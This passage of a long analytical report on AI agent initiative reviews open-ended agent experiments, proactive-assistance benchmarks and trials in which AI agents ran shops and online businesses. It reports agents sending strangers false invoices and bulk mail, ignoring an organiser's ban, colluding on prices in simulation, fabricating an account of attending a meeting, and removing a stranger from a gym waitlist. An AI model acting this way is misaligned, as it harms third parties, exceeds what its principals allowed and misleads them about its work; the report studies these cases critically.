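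| The operator | No operator, or one who sends the same fixed reply to everybody | The agents philosophise less |
| Saved notes | Notes from one model's fifth cycle, given to another model | The second model carries on with the first one's theme |
| Training | The same model before and after its developers train it to follow instructions | The project building appears only afterwards |
| Chance | At least 100 runs of each model, with raters who don't know which model produced which run | The differences between models shrink |

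A hundred runs would be enough to estimate how often a model builds a project, to within about 10 percentage points. A quicker way to test the influence of training would be to ask the same model, in a single message, what an AI might do with a free afternoon. If it mentions ant colonies or the Ship of Theseus as often as the agents choose them, the agents in the long runs are mainly acting out a familiar story.

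Testing whether the aim lasts would be more useful than tracing its theme to training. People's aims have outside causes too, so a link to training would not settle whether the aim is the agent's own. The researchers could interrupt the ant project with an unrelated task, remove all mention of ants from the instructions and notes except a list of unfinished files, and see whether the agent returns to the project.

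Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, ran some of these controls. They placed ten models in folders of invented records from a city, a hospital, a college and a waterway-monitoring programme, and gave them short prompts such as "Do what you want." Nothing but the agent changed the folders. There was no operator, and the agent could end the run at any time. They also tested the same models in a nearly empty folder, and with an explicit order to write a summary.

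With an open prompt, the agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but wrote something or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. With the explicit order, they produced something in 86.0 per cent of runs, but in only half of those had they read the records they were supposed to summarise. In about 80 per cent of the open runs, the agent wrote no file and kept going until it ran out of turns or time, often rereading the same material. A typical run by a small Llama model spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folders and also created four empty ones.

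Having records to work with made little difference overall. The agents produced something in 16.0 per cent of runs in the nearly empty folder, and the difference from the runs with records could easily be chance. But the effect varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 10.7 to 32.2 per cent when it had records, while the Llama model's fell from 49.3 to 33.9 per cent.

The wording affected how often an agent acted more than what it did. The Llama model produced something in 30 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the wording and settings, but the files it wrote were always empty filler. When one condition was repeated, the models ranked in a similar order, and nine of the ten had the same most common outcome as before. These results support Szeider's finding that models have stable habits, but suggest that a percentage based on three runs with one wording is unreliable.

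*Read and Ignore* differs from Szeider's experiment in both its models and its measures. Most of its models are smaller or older, and it counts files and self-set tasks, so an agent that spent fifty turns writing about philosophy would count as producing nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model in both. It ran for ten full cycles in all three of Szeider's runs because the software had no way for it to stop. In *Read and Ignore*, it typically read each file in the folder once, wrote one summary and ended the run.

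The agents also had no way to ask a question. In 32.4 per cent of the open runs with records, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. An employee who asks "what would you like me to do?" hasn't taken the initiative, but hasn't ignored the job either. In this experiment, asking and ignoring the job would both count as inaction.

### Longer runs and free weeks

Agents that run for weeks might develop projects that a fifty-turn test would miss. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six long-running agents that could post on the chat service Discord, and classified a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. Spontaneous messages grew to be the largest share. However, this measure doesn't show where an agent's goal came from, because a message sent to carry out an old order also counts as spontaneous if it follows 15 minutes of silence.

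The standard instructions for OpenClaw, the software behind those agents, describe a personal assistant and include the sentence "You have no independent goals". An agent's instructions may therefore require its apparent lack of ambition, just as they may require its curiosity.

*GenericAgent* (2026) reports an overnight session that began when the system detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Nobody gave the agent a task, so it chose its own from a list its developers had written, which consisted of routines for inspecting the system and improving itself. A policy ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes.

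The most varied record of agents choosing freely what to do comes from the AI Village, which the organisation Sage runs through its website AI Digest. Several agents share a group chat, and each has a computer with internet access. The organisers usually set a common goal, but every few weeks the agents choose their own. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the Village began with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 running for eight hours.

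During an early free week in late August 2025, one agent played the number puzzle 2048 and another finished an eight-article newsletter about AI. According to AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, the agents spent most of the week documenting computer faults that were probably their own mistakes.

The organiser tried to change these habits on 6 October. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reproduces the message, which encouraged each agent to pick a goal but banned creating documents or spreadsheets and reporting supposed bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer-generated art. GPT-5 archived AI research papers, and o3 tried to build a program to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, but formatting errors were still stopping it from working on the last day. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a document about AI governance that week despite the ban. On the third day the organiser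 had to remind the agents to focus on their own goals and stop waiting around.

This was the same Opus that philosophised in all three of Szeider's runs. In the Village, it surveyed websites that sell online courses, wrote the governance document and a history of the Village, and drew a timeline of AI. Of these, the history comes closest to self-examination, so Opus's interest in its own nature seems to depend on having little else to do. GPT-5 and o3, by contrast, built things in both settings. These conclusions are tentative because AI Digest's account is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and carries a warning that it might contain inaccuracies.

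In a later free period, beginning on 8 December, the organiser asked the agents to drop their previous goals and choose something entirely new. DeepSeek-V3.2 found a source of Village data and built a display of the Village's activity (AI Digest, 2025). In January 2026, the agents elected DeepSeek as leader after a three-way tie and a runoff, and it chose the goal for everyone. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* reports that the agents then spent three days debugging an interactive story and introduced new faults with each repair.

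The Village shows that agents with real tools will pick projects and work on them for days, and that choosing a project is much easier than finishing one. It can't show why they pick those projects, since the agents read one another's messages, remember earlier goals and take requests from the organiser.

### Scoring help that nobody asked for

In tests of proactive assistance, an agent watches a person's activity and has to spot a need the person hasn't stated. To check whether the agent was right, the researchers either plant the need or have people judge the help afterwards. The agent is right if it helps when help is welcome or stays quiet when it isn't. Its errors are missed needs and unwanted interventions.

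ProactiveBench, from 2024, was an early test of this kind. Its developers gave agents records of people's activity and had them propose tasks. A separate model, trained on human decisions to accept or reject such proposals, scored them. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents trained for this work reached an F1 score of 66.47 per cent.

An F1 score combines precision, here the share of offers that were right, with recall, the share of needs that the agent caught:

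F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the coffee shop's owner has 8 unstated needs in a week, and an assistant makes 10 offers, of which 6 meet a need. Precision is 6/10 and recall is 6/8, so F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 67 per cent. An assistant that makes 16 offers and meets all 8 needs has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives the same F1. The owner can't tell from F1 alone whether to expect two missed needs and four unwanted offers, as with the first assistant, or no missed needs and eight unwanted offers, as with the second.

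### Finding a problem in eighty documents

Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactivity*, made the needs harder to find. Their test, PROBE, has 1,000 invented cases. In each, the agent gets a description of an office worker, around 80 documents such as emails and calendar entries, and a list of about 25 possible actions. Some documents contain evidence of one problem, such as a colleague who is holding up a report. The agent has to find the evidence, identify the problem, choose the one action that solves it and specify details such as whom to write to.

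For identifying the problem, an agent gets 1 point if every detail is right, half a point if only minor details are wrong, and nothing if an essential detail is wrong, such as who is causing the delay. For the action, it gets 1 point if the choice is right and no important detail is missing, half a point if most of those details are there, and nothing otherwise. A language model marks the answers, and it agreed with human markers in 81 per cent of the cases they checked.

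GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 0.40 for the action. Pasternak and colleagues call this 40 per cent success, but an agent could also score 0.40 by earning half points on 80 per cent of the cases. The two models scored 0.42 and 0.43 for identifying the problem. The weakest model tested, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.05 for the action.

The agents mostly failed at finding the problem rather than at choosing what to do about it. When a leading model misidentified the problem, it had the root cause wrong in 65 to 85 per cent of cases, and it often blamed the wrong person. When it identified the problem correctly, it chose the wrong kind of action only about one time in ten, though it often left out details the action needed.

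Three people also tried 25 cases each and averaged 0.71 for the problem and 0.67 for the action. This doesn't show that people are better than the models at this job, because the people worked from summaries of about 1,000 words or word fragments, with all the irrelevant documents removed, while the models read more than 100,000.

PROBE measures missed needs but not unwanted interventions. Every case contains a problem, so PROBE doesn't penalize an agent for always assuming something is wrong. Pasternak and colleagues acknowledge that working out when to act remains unsolved.

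### When help is too early or too much

PROBE combines parts of proactive assistance that several other tests measure separately. In *π-Bench* (2026), a simulated user eventually states every requirement that the agent hasn't discovered. One score measures whether the agent or the user brought up the requirements, and another measures whether the agent finished the work. An agent that waits for instructions can do badly on the first and well on the second. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether an assistant can add something useful after the user has indicated that the job is done.

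Missing a need also counts as a failure only if the need was predictable. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) therefore marks which needs in its 200 scenarios an agent could reasonably foresee after dealing with earlier ones.

For HALO, the newest of these tests, Pei and colleagues built 400 scenarios with simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and payment apps, along with databases and files. They stopped each scenario at several points and let the agent look things up before it responded or did nothing. Twenty trained annotators then judged both the timing and the scope of 8,000 responses from ten models.

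An annotator first classifies the agent's response as one of four levels, then accepts or rejects it. The levels are doing nothing, drawing the user's attention to something, preparing something such as a draft, and carrying out an action with outside effects. Doing nothing counts as correct when the situation calls for restraint. If the annotator rejects an intervention, they also record whether it came too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much.

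Suppose a coffee shop's roaster emails that it will close for a week, and the shop has no order in place. An agent could probably remind the owner, and it might be acceptable to draft an order too. If the owner has written in her notes that she approves every order herself, the agent would overstep by placing one. If the roaster has only said that it might close, even a draft may be too early.

The table gives results for six of the ten models as percentages of each model's 800 responses. A response can be both too early and too much.

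| Model | Did nothing | Wrongly did nothing | Too early | Too much | Acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.13 | 7.38 | 10.50 | 7.00 | 72.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.75 | 6.75 | 10.88 | 8.38 | 69.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.63 | 0.88 | 21.38 | 14.63 | 65.25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.38 | 0.00 | 25.38 | 19.75 | 55.13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.63 | 9.63 | 22.50 | 11.75 | 41.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.00 | 1.50 | 27.75 | 17.25 | 30.38 |

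Of the 3,575 responses that annotators rejected, 61.2 per cent came too early or did too much, while only about 6 per cent wrongly did nothing. Qwen3.8-27B never wrongly did nothing, but only because it nearly always acted. Gemini 3.8 Flash did nothing in 241 of its 800 responses, and annotators agreed with that choice in 182 of them. Much of its lead over the other models came from these correct decisions not to act.

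Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened far more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash in the 623 situations that both faced. As a result, it scored 5.9 points higher on acceptable help but 20.7 points lower in cases where doing nothing would have been right. Of the two Qwen models in the table, the one that intervened more did better, so more restraint isn't always an improvement.

Whether an action was permitted could depend on small details. In one family scenario, a stored note authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent that message, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive.

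HALO's comparisons between models are more reliable than its absolute scores. For each scenario, one annotator judged every model's responses, so a strict annotator was strict with all the models. But the annotators had similar backgrounds, and other people might welcome help that these annotators found intrusive. The scenarios are also invented, so they aren't evidence of how often such needs arise in ordinary life.

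*Read and Ignore* found almost the opposite problem. Kozachek and Srivastava also told agents to "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", in folders where reviews were waiting and figures were missing. They had replaced one model from the main experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other models mentioned at least one of these problems in 59 per cent of runs but worked on one in only 3.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one in 87 per cent of its runs, though in 35 per cent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. The models in HALO are mostly newer, and they have to make a decision about one person at one moment, which may prompt action more than a folder of files does.

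One of HALO's four kinds of need is opportunity, an optional benefit that the person loses nothing by missing. Annotators accepted 55.85 per cent of responses in these scenarios, about the same as for problems and risks. The opportunity scenarios come closer than any of the other tests to the alertness that Kirzner expected of entrepreneurs, but they still fall short of it. HALO's software starts the agent at a chosen moment, in a scenario written to contain an opportunity, whereas a shop owner who notices parents standing in the cold has no assurance that there is anything to find.

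## Trials in which AI agents ran businesses

In a real market, nobody sets up an opportunity for an agent to find or grades its answer. Since 2025, several companies have given AI agents money, told them to run a business, and published the results. Most of the agents lost money. These losses are weaker evidence against machine initiative than they seem, because an agent can think of a business, start it and still find no customers, as many people do.

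### A simulated vending machine

The simplest trial uses no real money. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year. In the current version, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with 500 dollars, pays a fee of 2 dollars a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. The fee comes to 730 dollars over the year, so an agent that does nothing will go bankrupt.

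The agent works without human advice. It finds suppliers by searching the web, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Demand varies with the price, the weather, the season and the day. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or swap the goods, and some deliveries never arrive. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, more than the model can read at once, so the agent has to keep notes.

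The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly 63,000 dollars, or about 173 dollars a day, and even the top models make only a small fraction of that. The 63,000 dollars is an estimate, not a score that a person achieved.

The most recent result comes from a version in which Andon Labs gave Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 rival machines on the same simulated street and let them email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, 11,182 dollars, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it. This balance isn't strictly comparable with the 63,000 dollars, because rivals take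 some of the customers.

Vending-Bench tests how well an agent manages a business more than its ability to choose or start one. The agent can decide whether to stock crisps or cola, but it is assigned a vending machine and can't switch to another business, such as a laundry. On the scale used here, the benchmark therefore mostly tests initiative in means.

### Project Vend

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried the same thing with a real fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and they nicknamed it Claudius. They told it to run the shop without going bankrupt and let it sell more than the usual snacks and drinks. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work, such as restocking the fridge, and also acted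 as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

The shop lost money, and Anthropic openly explained why. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink for free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out. It announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

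One customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs 15 dollars online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It failed at something easier than Kirzner's alertness, which means noticing an opportunity that nobody has pointed out. Here the customer had pointed out the opportunity and named the price.

The ideas that did change the shop came from customers too. One jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which set off a run of orders for "specialty metal items". Another suggested taking pre-orders, and Claudius then launched a "Custom Concierge" service to take them.

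Andon Labs concluded in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents were clearly not ready to manage businesses by themselves. None had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in.

The latest report on the project, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes a next phase that went better. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a customer database, a web browser, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It still couldn't pay for anything, so that it would always check with a person before buying. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. The expansion wasn't Claudius's idea; Anthropic arranged it because employees elsewhere felt left out.

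People made most of the changes that helped, and one of the most effective was a rule that Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Management by the agents themselves was less useful. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, and discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message it miscalculated the gap between revenue of 2,649.20 dollars and a target of 15,000 by about 64 dollars. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite Cash.

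Anthropic also gave the set-up to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tried hard to break it. Futurism reports that the agents began with 1,000 dollars and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The episode is good evidence that people could talk the agents into bad decisions. But shops seldom face a whole newsroom of people trying to get things for free, so the result is a poor guide to how the agents would do with ordinary customers.

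### Andon Market and Andon Café

Andon Labs gave its next agent much more freedom. In 2026 the company's founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and turned it over to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna had $100,000, a company card and internet access.

Accounts differ on what Andon Labs told Luna to do. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, writes that the company told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Andon Labs' blog post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, says the company left Luna to "do whatever it wanted with" the shop. The difference affects who chose the project. Under the first account, Luna chose only the kind of store; under the second, it also chose to open one, though that is not a very surprising choice for an agent given a shop on a shopping street.

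Luna chose nearly everything else. It designed the logo, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It advertised for staff, interviewed them and hired two. People signed the lease, and SFist reports that they helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April. Luna had failed to schedule anyone to work that day and got one of its new employees to come in at the last minute. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (The Star, 2026) reports that the shop had an enormous number of candles and no price tags.

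By Luna's thirteenth day in business, a post in its name, *On Running a Real Business*, had mentioned a book club and consignment deals with local artists. In such deals, a shop usually pays for goods only after selling them. If these deals are real, they are a sensible way to save cash and a fair example of initiative in projects. But an agent's account of its own achievements needs checking, since Claudius once claimed to have attended a contract signing in person at the fictional home address of the Simpsons.

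Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The prediction was wrong, but the size of the loss is hard to establish. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, relaying a New York Times report, put it at 62,000 dollars after four months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a September SFGate report that the 100,000 dollars was down to 60,000, which would mean that a month later the loss was only 40,000 dollars. One outlet may have confused money lost with money left, or the reports may treat the rent differently, which comes to 30,000 dollars over four months at 7,500 dollars a month.

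The rent makes this business hard to save, since it adds up to 270,000 dollars over three years, nearly three times Luna's whole budget. SFGate also reported that the shop's revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the model. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), a member of staff said, "We're not pushing sales", and the founders had said from the start that they didn't expect the business to be lucrative.

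As an employer, Luna was lenient and forgetful. It approved every request for time off, even when that left the shop with no staff and closed it for the day. In August, Andon Labs dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, on Luna's recommendation. Headlines credited Luna, but Andon Labs had initiated the process. Stan explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

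The staff also did some of the managing. One employee told the Times that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. A clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

Andon Labs' other shop is a café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April with Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, in charge. Andon Labs signed the lease and people make the coffee, but Mona advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and made the job offers. According to TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee*, the café had taken more than 5,700 dollars by May and had less than 5,000 left of a budget of over 21,000. If the sales went into the same account, Mona had spent at least 21,700 dollars in the first weeks, much of it on setup costs that any new café has. It is too early to call the café a failure, and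 certainly too early to say that business "boomed", as the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) did after the first two weeks.

### One app and twenty-four hours

Bottleneck Labs, another company that experiments with agents, ran a trial with no premises or staff, described in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. The company gave the agent, which it called Saul, an unlocked Mac, an email address, $350 and an iPhone app called GutCheck that was already on sale. Saul had 24 hours and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

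Saul began well by checking the cash, the users and the code. It found several things to improve, but reasoned that finding users was a better use of its time than engineering. It then spent most of the day trying to reach users without success. Saul couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors stopped it from advertising through Apple and Meta.

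Saul's best idea was to approach a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, who might well want the app. It emailed the group's founder for permission to promote the app on their forum, and he agreed. When a check for automated visitors kept Saul out of the forum, the founder also agreed to its request that he post the message.

As the deadline approached, Saul's methods got worse. It sent a lot of email to people who had tested the app. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. It also set up a $99.50 campaign with a testing service to recruit 50 testers and give them an incentive to buy the app. At the end of the day, GutCheck had 66 users, up from 61, and no new revenue.

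Bottleneck Labs reported in a headline that Saul lost 447 dollars, but Saul's bank balance fell by only 99.50, from 350 to 250.50, which is exactly the price of the testing campaign. The other 347.50 is probably the cost of running the model, which processed 320.7 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of input. Bottleneck Labs counted that cost as part of the loss in its later trial. Saul chose to spend 99.50 of the roughly 447 dollars that the day cost its owners.

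Faulty equipment caused some of the trouble. The bank's system for issuing virtual cards was broken, which Bottleneck Labs admits it should have caught. The web browser also used up the computer's memory and froze everything for three hours, an eighth of the trial. Saul never noticed the cause.

### Seven models with nothing to sell

Bottleneck Labs then ran a trial that comes closer to testing whether an agent can start a business. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents, each running on a different model. Each had 300 dollars, a computer, a bank account, an email address, a way to take card payments and 72 hours. The order was "Make as much money as you can, starting now," with no mention of a product, customer or industry.

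The agents easily came up with business ideas. Qwen 3.8 built CodeProbe, which checked people's publicly available software for faults and offered a more thorough audit for a fee. Grok 4.5 quickly settled on rewriting CVs, because "people pay for that pain point immediately", and called its service ApplyBoost. GPT-5.6 Sol, again under the name Saul, offered to repair a company's web page within 48 hours.

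The seven agents sent 2,797 emails between them, but nobody bought anything. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to 20 possible clients and got no reply. Grok took 373 addresses from an online thread where people were looking for work and emailed them all. One recipient started a public thread to ask whether anybody else was getting ApplyBoost's messages, which by then were arriving about three times a day.

When Qwen reached the limits of its email accounts, it began using invoices to reach people, because the payment company Stripe emails a customer whenever a business issues one. It sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for audits it hadn't done. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok did the same on a smaller scale, with invoices for $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it found out, and cancelled the invoices.

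Almost all of the agents, though, spent most of the trial sleeping, which means they had issued a command to pause themselves. Sleeping can make sense while an agent waits for replies to an email, but one agent on Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row, over half the time it had.

The businesses attracted 11 genuine visitors and no users. The only payment was 5 dollars that Grok paid itself. The seven bank accounts together fell from 2,100 dollars to 1,740.20, and the models cost about another 2,800 dollars to run. That is about 400 dollars per agent, more than each agent's capital. An agent would have had to earn about 133 dollars a day to cover that cost.

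### A business about running a business

The longest of these online trials, described in Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, has barely begun. An agent called Tally has 100 dollars and 60 days to earn 10,000 dollars in revenue. A person opened the accounts and supplied a prepaid card. Tally decides what to sell, what to charge and where to find customers. It works in scheduled sessions a few times a day and remembers only what it has written in text files. Its rules ban spam, fake reviews and pretending to be human, and would have excluded much of what Bottleneck Labs' agents tried.

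Tally is selling a $39 guide to running an agent like Tally. It needs to sell 257 copies to reach its target. If one visitor in fifty bought a copy, that would take nearly 13,000 visitors, or about 220 a day. On its second day, at the end of September 2026, the site had 24 visitors and no sales. The final result is due in late November. Tally had also found another AI that was selling similar kits and had no revenue after about 200 days. It recorded this as evidence against its plan, but decided not to change course so early and wrote down some alternatives for day 14.

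That is more sensible than anything Saul did under pressure. In its note, Tally at least tries to make Knight's second estimate, of how far to trust the first. We will learn more from whether Tally acts on the note.

### What the agents started, and whose idea it was

A business that fails can still be the agent's own idea, and a profitable one can be somebody else's. The table separates the two.

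| Trial | What the agent started | Whose idea | Commercial result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Vend | Sales of metal cubes, pre-orders | Customers' | Losses, then few loss-making weeks, with much human support |
| Andon Market | A boutique and, by its own account, a book club and consignment deals | Andon Labs supplied the shop, Luna the concept | Down by about 40,000 or 62,000 dollars |
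| Andon Café | Recruitment and purchasing | Andon Labs' | Most of the budget gone by May |
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent | Tester campaign, approach to a patients' forum | The app was Bottleneck Labs', the methods Saul's | Five more users, no new revenue |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | Code audits, CV rewriting, web page repairs | The agents' | No revenue from customers |
| Running Unattended | A guide for owners of agents | Tally's | No revenue by day 2 |

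The seven-agent trial is the best evidence of initiative in projects. The instructions left the choice of business entirely open, and the agents chose different businesses and took them to strangers without help. Bottleneck Labs published full records of the runs, so readers can check whether the agents were given hints. Of these trials, Project Vend came closest to commercial success, but its agent contributed the fewest ideas of its own.

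None of the trials shows an agent choosing its own goal. Every agent was told to run or grow a business or to make money, and even the invoices were a way of carrying out that instruction.

### Where the failures came from

The agents had plenty of ideas, though ordinary ones. Schumpeter's theory suggests that an agent would start variants of existing businesses, and a boutique full of candles and a CV-rewriting service fit that very well. But ordinary ideas can't fully explain the agents' difficulties, because people make a living from boutiques and CV services. Schumpeter also expected trouble later, in winning over reluctant customers.

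The online businesses failed because the agents could write software in hours but couldn't get anybody to look at it. This was partly a lack of skill, since sending strangers unexpected invoices is unlikely to win clients. Websites also try to keep automated visitors out, a barrier that a person with the same app and the same $99.50 wouldn't have faced. Saul got past one of these barriers by politely asking a human.

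Some agents persisted too little and others too much. Muse stopped trying, and Luna forgot the attendance policy it had decided on. Other agents kept repeating a method that wasn't working. Qwen and Grok had already annoyed many people when they hit their email limits, and both treated the limit as a delivery problem, though a person might have taken it as a sign to send fewer emails.

The agents' lack of legal standing caused fewer failures than Foss and Klein's theory of ownership might suggest, because people signed the leases, obtained the permits, employed the workers and opened the bank accounts. Without them, Luna, which forgot to schedule staff, would have had no shop to run. In every trial the agent used someone else's assets and someone else bore the loss, so under Foss and Klein's theory each agent was at most an enterprising employee.

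Knight's account fits the results on routine work less well than the other accounts do. It implies that an agent should cope with restocking and ordinary pricing but struggle with large, unusual commitments. Claudius did keep track of its stock, but it sold goods for less than it had paid, a mistake that involves no deep uncertainty. Better tools and a checklist reduced that problem within a year. The early failures were therefore mostly in basic shopkeeping, and they can't show how an agent would handle a decision with no precedent.

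Townsend and colleagues' argument implies that agents should do worse in a live market than in a fixed simulation. Claude Opus 5 ended its simulated year with $11,182, while Luna lost tens of thousands of dollars running a shop. These results fit the argument but don't test it, because Opus 5 is a newer model than the one behind Luna, and the simulated machine's fee is $2 a day while the shop's rent is about $250. A test would need to run the same model in both settings with similar costs.

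Felin and Holweg doubted that a machine could design an experiment to settle whether an idea is sound. Saul's six price changes lend some support to their view. With around 60 users and an average of two hours between changes, nobody could have learned which price was best.

### Who ran the trials, and what they can be compared with

Andon Labs has a commercial interest in these results. It makes its money by testing AI models on real-world tasks, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, and Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among the companies it has worked with. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced a research preview, with a waiting list, of Pion, an agent that it says can run any company fully autonomously. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) says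 Andon Market has no clear purpose except to market the company behind it.

The founders give a different account in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), saying they use the shop to find out what Luna can't handle and to improve their tests. They have also said that they don't want a chain of AI-run stores. Both accounts may be true. The company's commercial interest doesn't favor only one kind of result either, because spectacular failures help it sell tests and successes help it sell Pion. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, described the businesses to Fortune (2026) as having no human "decision-makers". He later told the New York Times that Andon Market proves companies shouldn't give AI full control, which is much more consistent with the dismissal in August.

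Anthropic sells the model that ran its shop and had little reason to exaggerate the losses, so its report of them is more believable. Tally's position is more unusual because its product is the story of its own experiment, which might sell some copies even if it honestly reports a failure.

A bigger weakness is that nearly every trial except Vending-Bench is a single run. Bottleneck Labs' trial ran seven agents once each, all on different models, so the results can't rank the models. The results also don't prove that success is very unlikely, because if each agent had a 35 per cent chance of making at least one sale, all seven would still fail about one time in twenty. The agents also shared a set-up and a short deadline, which may have hurt all of them.

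The trials also lack a human comparison. A person with 300 dollars and three days might earn nothing from a new online business either, though they could earn money offline, for example by mowing lawns. A new boutique with a high rent can easily lose money for its first five months under a human manager. To find out whether Luna's losses are due to poor management or to the shop itself, Andon Labs would have to give several people the same budget, a shop on the same street and the same freedom to choose the stock. This would be expensive, at 7,500 dollars a month for each shop.

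## Actions nobody asked for, in tests and in live systems

Nobody told the agents in the business trials to send false invoices or bulk mail, though both served the order to make money. In 2026, agents took more serious steps that nobody had requested, mostly during tests of their hacking ability but also, by one man's account, while booking a fitness class. News reports often say that such agents "went rogue", which implies that they had plans of their own. Whether they did depends on what each agent was told to do and what it did beyond that, and some cases are much better documented than others.

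### A place in a fitness class

An Australian man named Andrew used an OpenClaw agent running one of Anthropic's Claude models to book fitness classes. The agent told him it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had removed the first person on the list as a test, so Andrew was now third. He told it to undo this, but it couldn't, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*.

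The agent's assigned goal was to get a place in a class. It added the early bookings and the cancellation, but accounts differ on whether Andrew prompted the cancellation. The Next Web, relying on the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that the cancellation came before he asked about the waiting list, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that it came afterwards. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that the question itself steered the agent toward the cancellation, since the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue. That is a fair point, but asking whether something is possible is different from requesting it.

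The evidence is thin because nearly all of it comes from Andrew, who works in the AI business. The gym's software company told the ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters. A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, citing the BBC, says the events took place in April and that Andrew has since deleted his blog post about them without explaining why. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, issued a notice about the case in August in response to the ABC's story, but did not independently confirm the story.

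ASD connected the case with "specification gaming", in which a program achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, wrote that he had long used this sort of example as a hypothetical in his talks about AI genies. Genies in stories grant wishes too literally, but this agent did not grant the wish, since removing one stranger left Andrew third in the queue and still without a place.

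### The AI Security Institute's test

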